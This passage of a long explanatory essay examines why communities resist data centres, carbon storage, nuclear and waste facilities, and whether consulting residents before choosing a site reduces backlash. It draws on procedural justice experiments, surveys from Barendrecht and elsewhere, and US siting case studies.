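The US ballot votes on data centres took place where somebody had cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot, and citizens had started more than half of the measures, so the results exaggerate how one-sided a vote in an average town would be. But opposition is clearly widespread. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

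It is harder to tell whether people were voting against the process or the buildings, since a vote for a ban is compatible with either. The exit poll question was about any new data centre, not just a secretive one, so the results suggest that much of the opposition does not depend on how a particular developer behaves. Kassir cited survey research in which voters mentioned electricity rates and blackouts more than any other local effects. They also named water use, noise and pollution. Telling people about property-tax savings did little to raise support unless they also heard evidence that electricity rates had not risen. Whether data centres do raise household bills is still unsettled, and probably varies by region. Drapeau, a consultant, thinks the basic problem is that companies take the profits and communities bear the long-term risks.

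Some of the ballot measures were mainly about who decides. In April 2026, for example, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed requiring voter approval for large tax-financing districts, which cities also use for data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

The one measure that failed in November was almost entirely about process. It would have required an independent technical review, more public information, at least one hearing and written findings before Harwood approved another large project, but would not have affected the data centre already under construction. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Hankey said it also covered other businesses and would have been a financial burden on such a small city. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports supporters' view that a campaign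 against the measure played a major role in the result. Headlines that called the result a vote for data centres described it poorly, though one small town's vote doesn't show that people are indifferent to process.

A permanent ban can also settle the question before anyone has made a proposal. When voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres, a supporter told *Governing* that the advantage was that future city councils could not overturn the decision. Under a moratorium, people can still change their minds in response to a later proposal.

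### More open projects

West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs. Its president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use them and thinks they are needed only when a company shares proprietary information. The parish put the project's documents on its website, including the water and power agreements, land appraisals and the signed contract with the company.

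Construction is going ahead. Openness has not stopped residents worrying about water, power, noise and the company's tax incentives, but people can look up what the incentives are. The case also shows that a large deal in Louisiana can go ahead without secrecy, contrary to Bourgeois's claim that without NDAs the agency's work "just doesn't happen". It is weaker evidence about early consultation, because NPR describes what the parish published but does not mention any chance for residents to choose another site or reject the project.

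In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developer already had a $6 billion commitment from the cloud company CoreWeave when local officials began negotiating with the developer. The talks took several months and produced a contract that caps the data centre's water use at 20,000 gallons a day, commits it to clean energy and sets strict noise limits, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026). The officials negotiated over details, but they changed things that people living near data centres often complain about.

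## Does being heard after the decision make people accept it?

Residents of Boyce, Louisiana, got a town hall meeting only after the local board had approved the data centre. Officials who hold such a meeting may hope that people will accept a decision more readily once they have had their say. Psychologists call a chance to state one's views "voice", and they distinguish pre-decision voice, given while the choice is still open, from post-decision voice, given after it has been made.

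### A work goal that students could discuss but not change

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) compared giving an opinion before a decision with giving one afterwards. An experimenter set a work goal for each of 180 male students. Some had no say in it. Others learned the goal and then gave their opinion, although the experimenter had told them that nothing they said could change it. The rest gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal.

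| When the student could speak | Average rating of the procedure's fairness (out of 5) | Average perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| After the experimenter set the goal | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Before the experimenter set the goal | 3.70 | 3.26 |

The experiment tested two theories of why people want a say. According to the instrumental theory, which dates from work by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s, people value voice because it helps them get a better outcome. If that were the only reason, they would not value speaking after the decision. According to the group-value theory, an invitation to speak shows people that the authority respects them as members of the group. If so, voice should make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the outcome.

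Both theories were partly right. Students who spoke too late to change the goal rated the procedure 0.72 points fairer than students who never spoke, as the group-value theory predicts. Students who spoke beforehand rated it another 0.55 points fairer, which fits the instrumental theory. Speaking late therefore produced a little over half of the total gain in perceived fairness.

Students who spoke after the decision felt more control than students who said nothing, even though the experimenter had just told them they had none. Perhaps they didn't believe the experimenter, or perhaps talking about the goal felt like influence in itself. Either possibility complicates the test of the theories, because some of the benefit of speaking late may have come from influence the students only imagined. Lind and colleagues found that perceived control statistically accounted for some, but not all, of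 voice's effect on fairness ratings.

The students who spoke early saw the experimenter lower the goal afterwards, so they had evidence that speaking worked, and less work to do. Some of their 0.55-point advantage over those who spoke late may reflect these differences instead of the timing. The comparison between late voice and no voice doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for a developer who has already chosen a site.

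This comparison is also the one most useful to a cynical developer. If people find a procedure fairer when they can speak, even if speaking changes nothing, an authority can hold hearings to gain goodwill and ignore what people say. Lind and colleagues warned that their finding could be abused in this way. In their study, however, the experimenter was honest with people who spoke after the decision about how little their opinions could do.

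Other experiments support the idea that people value voice for more than its results. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017) let some participants state their opinion before an authority made a decision about them. Those participants later treated the authority more kindly, whatever it had decided. This suggests that early voice helps even when it doesn't get people an easier goal. However, the authority in that experiment was impartial, unlike a company that has already bought its site.

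People may not need to use an opportunity to speak for it to make a procedure seem fairer. *Action or opportunity*, a Rice University thesis, reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, while actually speaking did not.

### The frustration effect

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described how people who voice their opinions and still get a bad outcome can end up more dissatisfied than people who were never asked. Folger called this the frustration effect. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues (1979) found it among participants who learned that a peer also thought their outcome was unfair.

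One plausible explanation is that people who were never asked can excuse the authority by supposing it didn't know about the problem, while those who explained the problem at a hearing know that the authority heard about it and went ahead anyway.

The effect is especially relevant to siting because of the role peers play in it. Neighbours of a proposed plant can usually talk to each other after a hearing and find that they all feel ignored, whereas laboratory participants often have nobody to compare their experience with.

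### Pseudo voice in a Dutch health care organisation

Pseudo voice is an invitation to speak from someone who does not intend to consider the answer. Gerdien de Vries, a social psychologist, studied it with Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel in a Dutch health care organisation, and later summarised the results for managers on a London School of Economics blog.

The researchers invited 325 employees to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, and 137 did. The employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager took their input into account, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Fourteen managers answered most of the same questions.

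De Vries and colleagues inferred pseudo voice from questionnaires in which an employee reported both an opportunity to speak and a manager who disregarded what employees said. They did not ask whether the manager was pretending. Employees with more opportunity to speak generally spoke up more, but the link was weaker among those who felt disregarded. Employees who spoke up less reported more conflict with their colleagues. The researchers suggested that people who cannot influence their manager take out their frustration on safer targets, but they did not test this explanation.

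Among employees who rated their manager's disregard at 2.47 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7, having an opportunity to speak was associated with more speaking up and, through that, with less conflict. Above that level, the link was no longer statistically significant. The benefits of an invitation therefore seem to fade as people feel more ignored, but this doesn't show that a sham invitation is worse than none. The employees also answered all the questions at one time, so the causation could run the other way. People in a quarrelsome team might stop speaking up and then decide that their manager never listened.

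Surprisingly, the managers rated their own disregard for employees' input at 2.50 on average, higher than the employees' rating of 2.08. De Vries concluded that employees were deceived more often than they realised. A sample of fourteen managers is weak support for that conclusion, especially since a manager can disregard a suggestion without having planned to. Still, people may sometimes receive pseudo voice without noticing, and feel well treated.

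De Vries and colleagues thought that pseudo voice might work for a single decision, but that employees would notice it over a series of decisions and come to distrust later invitations to give their opinions, including sincere ones. They advised managers to ask for opinions only if they could also show employees how they had used them.

### The Groningen experiments on energy projects

Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2019), environmental psychologists at the University of Groningen, have come closer to testing decide-announce-defend itself. For *Effects of trust and public participation on acceptability of renewable energy projects*, they went door to door in Groningen and in Zhangjiakou, a city in northern China, and asked residents to imagine that an energy company was planning to put solar panels in their neighbourhood.

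Some residents read that they and their neighbours could influence everything, including the number of panels and where they would go. Others read that the company had already decided the number and location, and that they could influence only details such as the panels' type and colour. Seabrook's opponents got this kind of consultation, limited to details, for years, but Charminster's villagers never did. The researchers also told half of the people in each group to imagine that they trusted the company, and the other half to imagine that they did not.

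Residents then rated the project from −3 (very unacceptable) to 3 (very acceptable). The effect size, η² (eta squared), is roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for.

| | Groningen (91 people) | Zhangjiakou (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating with influence over everything | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Average rating with influence over details only | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| Effect of influence (η²) | 0.10 | 0.27 |
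| Average rating with high trust | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Average rating with low trust | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| Effect of trust (η²) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Interaction of influence and trust (η²) | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The interaction between trust and influence is the most useful result for a developer. In both cities, the project was least acceptable to people who distrusted the company and could influence only details. In Groningen, either trust or influence over the main decisions raised the rating, and having both raised it no further. A trusted company there could therefore choose the location by itself with little loss of acceptance. In Zhangjiakou, trust helped when people could influence only details, but influence over the main decisions raised the ratings further, whether or not people trusted the company.

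*Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments, mostly on psychology students, that tested whether influence increases acceptance by making the process seem fairer. In one, an energy company planned a wind park outside the city and either made all the decisions alone or shared them with a board on which citizens held half the seats.

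The other two experiments used a plan that students would mind more. Their faculty wanted to move lectures to energy-efficient buildings outside the city centre and hold them from early morning to late evening, and at weekends. Some students read that they would have a say on the whole plan and could propose alternatives. Others read that the faculty had already decided on the move, but students could help choose whether morning classes began at seven or eight and whether weekend classes fell on Saturday or Sunday. In the last experiment, the researchers also asked students to sign up for a meeting about the plan, to make their participation seem more real.

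| Experiment | People analysed | Fairness of the process (more influence / less) | Acceptability of the project (more influence / less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind park (scale 1 to 7) | 90 | 4.27 / 3.05 | 5.03 / 4.88 |
| Lectures (scale −3 to 3) | 142 | 1.55 / 0.23 | 1.09 / 0.42 |
| Lectures, with sign-up (scale −3 to 3) | 129 | 1.38 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.98 |

More influence made the process seem fairer in all three experiments, by roughly 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations, a medium to very large effect. It made the project clearly more acceptable only in the first experiment on lectures. The small differences in the other two could easily be due to chance. Students can evidently think the faculty is handling the matter fairly and still not want a lecture at seven in the morning.

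In each experiment, people who thought the process fairer also found the project more acceptable. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that influence raises acceptance by making the process seem fairer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned influence at random but only measured fairness, and students who liked the plan may have judged the faculty's process more generously. When the researchers held fairness constant, greater influence was associated with lower acceptability in two of the three experiments. They suggested that people might doubt whether citizens are competent to design an energy project.

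That possibility led to further experiments in *The more public influence, the better?* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 215 people in the Netherlands and 244 in China. The experiments compared a panel on which residents and company experts decided together about a local wind project with a residents-only panel. Some of the residents-only panels could ask the experts for advice.

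Giving residents full control was no more popular than having them share it with experts. In the Netherlands, the type of panel accounted for less than one per cent of the variation in how acceptable people found the process, the final decision or the project. In China, people found the final decision less acceptable when residents decided without experts than when both decided together (η² = 0.056 across the three versions). Respondents in both countries thought the mixed panel had the most expertise. These results give developers some reason to doubt that any real concession will lead residents to demand complete control.

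A pilot study for the same paper tested something closer to empty consultation. It again used the plan to move lectures, and included versions in which students had no part in the decision, in which the faculty would seriously consider their opinions but decide by itself, and in which students shared the decision. Students who would be consulted rated the process about 0.9 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale than those who had no part, and sharing the decision raised the rating no further. But neither consultation nor sharing the decision made the decision or the project significantly more acceptable. The pilot was also small, with 22 valid answers from students who had no part and 29 from those who would be consulted.

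All of these scenarios were hypothetical. Participants didn't have to look at the wind turbines, or sit through a meeting and then see what the company did with their comments. Most also liked the projects to begin with. Even in the least favourable conditions of the solar experiment, the average rating of the panels was probably far higher than the rating Barendrecht's residents would have given to storing carbon dioxide under their houses.

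The experiments show that influence over the main decision is better than influence over details, but they do not compare influence over details with no consultation at all. That comparison matters to a developer who has already chosen a site, because those are the only two options left.

### Evidence from workplaces and public services

One workplace experiment seems to show that letting people give their views after a decision works very well. Hunton, Price and Hall studied 80 employees of a data-processing firm who had voted on a decision (*A field experiment examining the effects of membership in voting majority and minority subgroups*, 1996). Employees on the losing side produced 41 per cent less than those on the winning side. After they had a chance to give their views on the decision, their output rose by 34 per cent, which would close about half of the gap. They also thought the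 process was fairer and felt more committed to the work, but they were no more satisfied with the decision itself.

According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), an investigation by Bentley University, where James Hunton had been a professor, concluded that he had fabricated data in two papers and might have destroyed evidence. Retraction Watch eventually counted 37 retractions of his work. The investigation covered his work at Bentley, whereas the 1996 experiment came from universities in Texas and Florida. The 1996 figures may still be accurate, but they cannot carry much weight unless independent researchers get similar ones.

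Studies of public services offer sounder field evidence, though on a broader question. *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States* reports a survey that interviewed the same people about welfare services three times. This let the researchers separate changes in one person's experience from lasting differences between people, which a one-time survey like the Dutch one cannot do. Both satisfaction with the quality of services and the experience of having a voice in them affected people's trust in politics. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), which draws on a 2025 survey across its member and candidate countries, also treats people's sense that they can influence government as a key driver of trust.

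However, people who have a say in a welfare service can often still change something, such as the next appointment or the next decision about a benefit. These studies support giving people a say in general, but neither they nor the survey of residents during the Barendrecht dispute isolates the effect of having a say too late to change the decision.

### Why late voice sometimes soothes and sometimes angers

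The results conflict less once we consider that people often don't notice when a consultation is empty. In the Groningen pilot, only 29 of the 57 students who read that the faculty would make the final decision said so when asked who would decide. Of the 60 who read that the participating students would have the final say, only 14 answered correctly. The researchers blamed their own wording, and many students may have assumed that people who discuss a plan together also decide it together. In the main Dutch experiment, which stated separately who would take part and who would decide, more than 90 per cent answered correctly.

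The people in Lind's study who spoke after the decision felt some control even though they had been told they had none, and they may have made the same assumption. It is easy to make about a friendly conversation of a few minutes, but much harder to maintain when a company is levelling the ground, as at Boyce, or building a weather tower on the island it says it has not chosen.

Not everyone will notice that a hearing is a sham. If people value the opportunity to speak more than speaking itself, many will be content to know that a hearing took place. In the Groningen experiment where researchers asked students to sign up for a meeting, only 25 of 129 wanted to go. People who stay at home may never find out whether anyone listened. The people who attend are likely to be those who care most about the project, and they are also best placed to discover that the meeting was a sham and to organise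 against it.

People's expectations also matter. Lind's experimenter promised the late speakers nothing, so leaving the goal unchanged broke no promise, but pseudo voice does involve a promise. Price and colleagues (1998), in *Reactions to majority voting procedures and amelioration of voting minority member responses*, found a related pattern in a laboratory. When a decision-maker ignored a vote, the majority reacted more strongly than the minority, presumably because they had expected to get their way. Price was also one of Hunton's co-authors in 1996, so this result too would be more convincing with independent support.

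People will therefore probably see a developer as slightly fairer if it admits that the site is settled and asks what they think of it. If it pretends that the choice is still open, it may seem fairer still at first, but then lose that gain along with people's trust. On this view, Central Maine Power's denials at Searsport were a worse mistake than its early choice of an island.

But admitting that the decision has already been made doesn't guarantee a good reception. The ministers who explained their decision in Barendrecht's theatre did not pretend it was still open, and the audience booed them anyway. Barendrecht's residents thought the government was putting their homes and perhaps their lives at risk, whereas Lind's students only had to put up with a work goal in an experiment.

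How the stakes change the effect of a fair process is less clear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed research on reactions to decisions and argued that people care more about the procedure when the outcome is bad for them. On that account, high stakes should make a fair hearing more valuable and a rigged one more infuriating. Liu and colleagues, however, cited research suggesting that fairness matters very little when people think a project is highly risky, because they then judge it mainly by its risks and benefits. Both may be right about different cases, since a fair process may help someone accept a noisy road but do little for someone who expects to be poisoned.

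By a rough calculation from the Groningen figures, fairness might do little to change a determined opponent's mind. In the three experiments from 2020, each extra point of perceived fairness went with 0.48 to 0.67 extra points of acceptability. If fairness caused all of this increase, and the same relationship held for strong opponents, a resident who rated a project's acceptability at −3 would need about 4.5 to 6.25 extra points of perceived fairness to become neutral. The fairness scale spans only six points, so a late hearing is unlikely to raise perceived fairness enough.

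Most of these experiments involved a single decision, while a siting dispute involves many meetings, each giving residents another opportunity to find out that nobody is considering their comments. If the chance of finding out were 5 per cent at each meeting, it would be about 64 per cent over 20 meetings (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real chance will vary from meeting to meeting.

Repetition matters less to a data centre developer, which can move to a new town where few people attended its last meetings, than to a local council or flood agency, which has to deal with the same residents for decades. The council or agency may be able to settle some matters by itself without much protest, as the trusted company in the Groningen experiment could, but residents become less likely to accept this each time they discover a sham consultation.

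## Is the order of decision and consultation what causes the backlash?

Developers who chose a site before consulting anyone often met fierce opposition, but their opponents usually had other reasons to be angry. For example, residents may think storing carbon dioxide under their town is dangerous whether or not the company consulted them first.

The order caused the backlash if the same developer, with the same need and the same public, would have met less opposition by consulting before choosing. Early consultation could reduce opposition by avoiding the resentment people feel when they are asked late, whatever they think of the project. It could also lead to a different site or design that people dislike less. An apology for consulting late might ease the resentment, but it would not improve a badly chosen site.

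The backlash could also have several other explanations. People may think the facility is dangerous, fear for the value of their homes, object to carrying a burden for everyone else, or have distrusted the government for years. Some would oppose the facility wherever it was built. ClimateXChange's *Public perceptions of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2026), a review written with Scotland in mind, concludes that unaddressed worries about safety and a lack of public engagement can both contribute to a project's failure. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much each contributes.

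### What 811 Barendrecht residents thought

In May 2010, six months before the Dutch government cancelled the Barendrecht project, interviewers telephoned 811 residents. They said the survey was about satisfaction with the neighbourhood, so that people with strong views on carbon storage would not be more likely to take part. Of those who knew of the plan, 85 per cent thought it quite bad or very bad (ter Mors, Terwel and Daamen, 2011, *Report on surveys among residents*).

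Most of the rival explanations fit what a majority of residents believed. Eighty per cent thought the storage would be unsafe, and 72 per cent thought it very likely that house prices would fall. Eighty-six per cent thought the decision-making was unfair, and 55 per cent had no trust at all in the people who would make the final decision. The table gives the average rating of the plan, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), for each view on three of these questions.

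| | Most negative answer | Fairly negative | Fairly positive | Most positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the storage | 1.08 | 1.48 | 2.52 | 2.94 |
| Fairness of the decision-making | 1.15 | 1.56 | 2.42 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the decision-makers | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.62 | 3.23 |

The three rows look similar. Even the few people who thought the storage was completely safe were, on average, neutral at best about the plan, so fear of a leak cannot fully explain the lack of support.

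To separate the explanations, the researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how well each answer predicts people's ratings when their other answers are the same. The predictors together explained 53 per cent of the variation in ratings. Perceived safety of the storage was the strongest predictor, with a beta of 0.37, meaning that a person one standard deviation more confident in the storage's safety rated the plan 0.37 standard deviations higher, other answers being equal. Trust in the decision-makers, expected house prices, perceived fairness, and the perceived influence of residents and of Shell also helped to predict the ratings. Satisfaction with the available information did not, and most people did not want more information.

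The regression cannot show what would have happened if Shell had consulted first, because everyone in the survey had lived through the same sequence of decisions. Respondents differed in how fair they thought the process was, but they may have thought it unfair because they disliked the plan. Ter Mors and colleagues warned that a correlation does not show which of two things affects the other. The interviews also took place more than two years after Shell's first public meeting, which gave people plenty of time to make their opinions of the plan, the company and the process consistent with one another.

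The figure for safety is just as hard to interpret. Terwel and Daamen (2012), in *Initial public reactions to carbon capture and storage (CCS)*, compared people who would live near a storage site with people who would not. In both groups, trust in government affected how people judged the risks and benefits, and those judgements affected their inclination to protest. If choosing Barendrecht early made residents distrust the government, and distrust made the gas seem more dangerous, the 0.37 for safety includes some of the effect of the order. But some of the effect of fear could also be counted as an objection to the process, since someone terrified of the gas may consider any process that could approve it unfair.

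The survey weakens two of the rival explanations in their simplest forms. If people had opposed the plan mainly to protect their own wealth, homeowners should have disliked it more than tenants, but both groups rated it 1.50 on average. The survey also shows that not everyone insisted on getting their way. Although 86 per cent of residents found the plan unacceptable, 39 per cent said they would "probably" or "certainly" accept the final decision whatever it was, so at least a quarter must have found the plan unacceptable and still been inclined to accept the decision. Another 22 per cent said they would "certainly not" accept it. Taken literally, they would also reject a decision to cancel the plan, but 73 per cent of residents expected approval, and many were probably answering with that in mind.

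### Why the government gave up on Barendrecht

The cause of the backlash may not be the cause of the cancellation, since a town's anger does not always stop a project. Van Egmond and Hekkert traced the Barendrecht project through parliamentary debates, interviews and published research, and put much of the blame for its cancellation on national politics. The government initially assumed that everyone agreed carbon storage was necessary. As local opposition grew, politicians began to dispute both the location and the technology itself. The project had little solid outside support, its opponents were well represented, and repeated delays wore out its early supporters.

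A later Dutch dispute fits this account. The seaside towns of Katwijk, Noordwijk and Zandvoort fought a wind farm that would be visible from their beaches, and more than 53,000 people signed a petition against it. The towns complained, much as Barendrecht had, that the government listened to them but took no notice. Parliament approved the plans almost unanimously in November 2016. The government had already agreed its wind power targets with forty civil society organisations, and few politicians wanted to upset that deal. At Barendrecht, by contrast, the cabinet fell in February 2010 before the project was settled, and the next coalition agreed to drop the plan if it lacked local support.

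Van Egmond and Hekkert advised governments to guarantee national support before starting such a project. This would probably have helped Shell, but it could also make local consultation less meaningful, because a ministry that has promised the whole country a storage site is less free to listen to the town above it. The advice is easier to reconcile with early consultation if the national agreement covers only the technology and leaves the location open.

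### The same method at Wiscasset and Searsport

Deciding before consulting is not enough on its own to cause a revolt. Wiscasset had its nuclear plant running by 1972 with little opposition, though O'Hare and colleagues thought that Searsport's developers had failed with the same approach. When Central Maine Power promoted the Sears Island plant, it used Wiscasset as its model and invited Searsport's residents to inspect the plant there.

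Trust had changed between the two projects. A National Research Council committee, reviewing a later dispute in New York, found that Americans' trust in government began to decline in the mid-1960s and fell more sharply in the 1970s. *Discussion and Conclusions*, the committee's closing chapter, adds that distrust of nuclear technology may have grown from the mid-1970s. Wiscasset's plant was finished by then, while Central Maine Power announced its plans for Sears Island in August 1974. Environmental laws passed around 1970 had also given opponents new legal powers.

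The comparison is flawed because Central Maine Power misled people about its preferred site at Searsport, and a rule about earthquake faults did more than protesters to stop the plant. But it suggests that deciding first may do a lot of damage where people don't trust the developer and have the means to fight it, and little elsewhere. The solar panel experiment in Groningen suggests the same.

Responses to the Searsport project also differed between towns, although all of them faced the same company and the same early choice of site. Searsport wanted the plant and expected tax revenue from it, while opposition gathered in surrounding towns that would receive none. The distribution of benefits and burdens can explain this difference, but the order of decisions cannot, because it was the same for every town.

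Paying the neighbouring towns might not have been enough, though. In another discussion of waste disposal, the National Academies doubted that benefits would change the minds of a committed minority of opponents. Research suggested that, for risks people dread, fairness may depend less on whether the benefits outweigh the risks than on how widely society shares the risk and how it decides who bears it. If so, process and distribution partly overlap as explanations. People may object to a late consultation partly because others have already decided to place the risk on them.

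### Opponents who would accept no site

New York State spent eight years and $55.2 million looking for a site to dispose of low-level radioactive waste, and the legislature ended the search in 1995 without one. The National Academies found that some opponents had said they would accept no site, whatever the technical case for it. Others refused to take part. Earlier consultation would not have won over the people who rejected every site.

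Early on, the state's siting commission informed the public, took comments before making decisions and encouraged responses to draft plans. Few people responded, probably because they didn't connect statewide screening with their own towns. Interest surged when the commission named particular areas, but by then it had fixed the method for comparing them. It then made critical decisions without adequate public review, and when it met strong opposition, it continued with its procedures instead of stopping to find out what was wrong.

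Consulting earlier may not be enough on its own, because hardly anyone comes until a developer has named possible sites, and by then the choice has narrowed. Consultation probably has to continue while the developer cuts a long list of sites to a short one, with the list still open to change.

Opponents in New York also had good technical grounds for complaint. The scoring system favoured areas about which the commission had little data. A site could do badly on the criteria for containing waste and still stay on the list by scoring well on social and economic ones. The commission also broke its own rules when it picked five potential sites. State and federal deadlines made these problems worse by giving the commission only 19 months to find and study a site. The review concluded that engaging the public takes time and is necessary, but is not enough without a community willing to accept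 the facility.

### Quiet successes get no case studies

Researchers and journalists tend to write about siting disputes rather than landfills that open on time. O'Hare and colleagues chose their three main cases because they ended badly. Social scientists call this "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain.

Suppose developers propose 200 facilities. They choose the site before consulting in 160 cases and consult first in 40, and a fifth of the projects in each group fail. Of the 40 failures, 32, or 80 per cent, followed decide-announce-defend. Someone who studied only the failures might blame the method, although in this example projects fail at the same rate either way.

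Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet avoided this problem by starting with places instead of protests. They studied 20 American communities where developers had proposed large energy projects that the federal government considered environmentally risky. McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one of the 20 produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived and tame. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs. The publisher's summary of their book, *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, likewise describes the overall level of opposition as very low.

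Federal reviews usually begin after a developer has picked a site, so most of these communities probably heard about the choice only after it was made. If so, deciding first usually doesn't produce a protest movement. But counting protests misses lawsuits, angry letters and hostile council votes, and a project can fail without any protests.

Studies of completed projects have the opposite bias, because they leave out projects that opponents stopped. Juniper Katz and colleagues analysed 686 large solar facilities that began operating in the United States between January 2022 and November 2023. They found little or no conflict at 56 per cent of them and a high level at 19 per cent, according to UMass Amherst, Katz's university. Developers surveyed in 2023, however, put local ordinances and community opposition among the top three causes of delays and cancellations. Both findings can be true,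 because the developers were also thinking of projects they never built.

### Comparing many sitings

A fairer test would compare successes with failures. In 1990 a national workshop drew up the Facility Siting Credo, a list of principles for siting unpopular facilities. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024) counts fourteen. Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, then studied 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. They asked people involved how far each process had followed the principles, and determined separately whether each attempt had succeeded.

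Trust between the developer and the host community was important. Siting was most likely to succeed when the community thought the facility's design was appropriate and believed it met local needs. Public participation also mattered, particularly when it helped people see the facility as the best way to meet those needs. Asking communities to volunteer to host the facility looked promising.

These results are consistent with early consultation helping, but they don't isolate its effect, since extensive participation can still come late. People who know that a project failed may also remember less trust than there was, and 29 cases are too few to separate the effects of fourteen principles. Kunreuther and colleagues called their ranking preliminary.

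Research on wind farms has similar limits. *Is local opposition taking the wind out of the energy transition?* (2024) describes a literature based mostly on descriptive surveys, in which residents often complain of too little involvement and transparency. Some researchers instead use election results to see whether voters punish politicians they associate with a wind farm. This adds evidence of behavior to the survey answers, but researchers cannot tell from a lost election whether voters disliked the turbines or the way the politician approved them.

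To test the effect of the order itself, researchers would need a list of every proposal, including abandoned ones, with the dates when the developer first committed money to a site and first consulted the public. They would also need to compare projects that seemed equally dangerous. Even then, developers that consult early may differ in other ways, such as being more flexible or having projects they expect people to like. The best evidence would come from a law that changed the order for some projects but not for similar ones. Until someone finds such a case, the Groningen experiments, which assigned influence at random but used imaginary projects, are better evidence about cause than any of these comparisons.

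### Is it just NIMBY?

Those who doubt that the process matters often say that opponents simply do not want the facility near them. Laws and Susskind objected to the label NIMBY as an insult, but researchers can also test what it implies, which is that people support a technology in general and oppose it only close to home.

In *More power to them*, Rand, Hoesch and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national sample of Americans living within three miles of a large solar project. Most were neutral or favourable about building more solar in or near their communities, and the researchers rejected the NIMBY explanation. Support depended more on whether people thought solar helped or harmed their quality of life, the landscape, property values and the community's priorities. But people who saw their local project more often tended to be less supportive, so closeness had some bearing on support. The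 survey covered only places where a project had gone ahead.

People usually express more support for renewable energy in national polls than when asked about their own area. Rand and colleagues suggest that a local proposal draws attention to effects people had not considered, which could explain the gap without assuming selfishness. For example, someone who likes panels on roofs may be shocked by the size of a solar farm.

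Ter Mors and colleagues concluded that NIMBY feelings may have contributed to the opposition in Barendrecht but could not fully account for it, because distrust and the unfairness of the process also contributed. Two-thirds of residents thought measures against global warming very desirable, yet they disliked the storage plan as much as everyone else did, which seems to fit the NIMBY label. But only 19 per cent thought it very likely that the plan would help to combat global warming, so many could favour such measures and oppose the plan without contradicting themselves.

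Terwel and Daamen likewise found that NIMBY feelings did not necessarily dominate first reactions to local storage plans, although fear of local accidents made nearby residents more inclined to protest. This is unsurprising because a leak would harm the people living above the storage site. Even a resident who objects only because the site is close can reasonably ask why the developer chose it over others, and a developer that has studied only one site has no good answer.

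### Does more participation only add delay?

If many opponents would object no matter when they were consulted, consulting them earlier might only give them more time to organise. Barendrecht lends this view some support, because the project lost its allies as a result of delay. Developers and governments that want to build quickly therefore have a reason to keep consultation short.

Recent American evidence suggests that participation need not take very long. State authorities in 19 states approved 90 per cent of the wind and solar projects they reviewed, most of them within about a year, according to UMass Amherst's *New study by Juniper Katz maps how fast states approve wind and solar projects*. Some states took twice as long as others. In another article, also summarised by UMass Amherst, Katz and colleagues attribute delays to overlapping rules, the number of state and local authorities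 involved, and public engagement that comes at the wrong time. On this account, poorly timed consultation can delay a project, just as extensive consultation can.

Moving the decision away from the town might reduce conflict. In Katz's solar study, projects that went through state permitting had less conflict than those that local governments reviewed alone or jointly with the state. Katz told Electrek that this does not prove state permitting is better. Less visible conflict might mean that residents were content, or that the hearing was too far away for them to attend.

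After its townships had spent a decade passing moratoriums and other barriers to renewable energy, Michigan passed a law that lets developers of large wind and solar projects apply directly to the state. Inside Climate News' *A New Michigan Law Countering Local Opposition to Renewable Energy* reported in April 2025 that the law had drawn a new backlash from the townships.

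## How does consent-based siting work, and where has it produced a site?

Consent-based siting gives communities the power to refuse, whereas Michigan responded to local refusals by letting developers bypass the townships. An early American reform offered communities money, advice and a role in negotiations, but almost no power to refuse.

### The Massachusetts law of 1980

O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson had a chance to turn their ideas into law. In 1979 John Bewick, the Massachusetts environment secretary, hired O'Hare as an assistant secretary. A year later, legislators made Sanderson staff director of their special commission on hazardous waste. The commission submitted a draft, and the legislature passed a siting law on 15 July 1980 to speed up the building of safe treatment and disposal plants, according to the ruling in *Town of Warren v. Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council*.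 Bacow joined the siting council that the law created.

O'Hare and colleagues believed that siting failed partly because neighbours had no way to share in a project's benefits or to bargain over the size of their share. If a waste plant is worth 100 to the state and does 20 worth of harm nearby, the developer can pay the neighbours 30 and everybody is better off. The earliest explicit proposal they knew of to pay the neighbours of waste facilities was in a 1972 paper by David Gordon Wilson.

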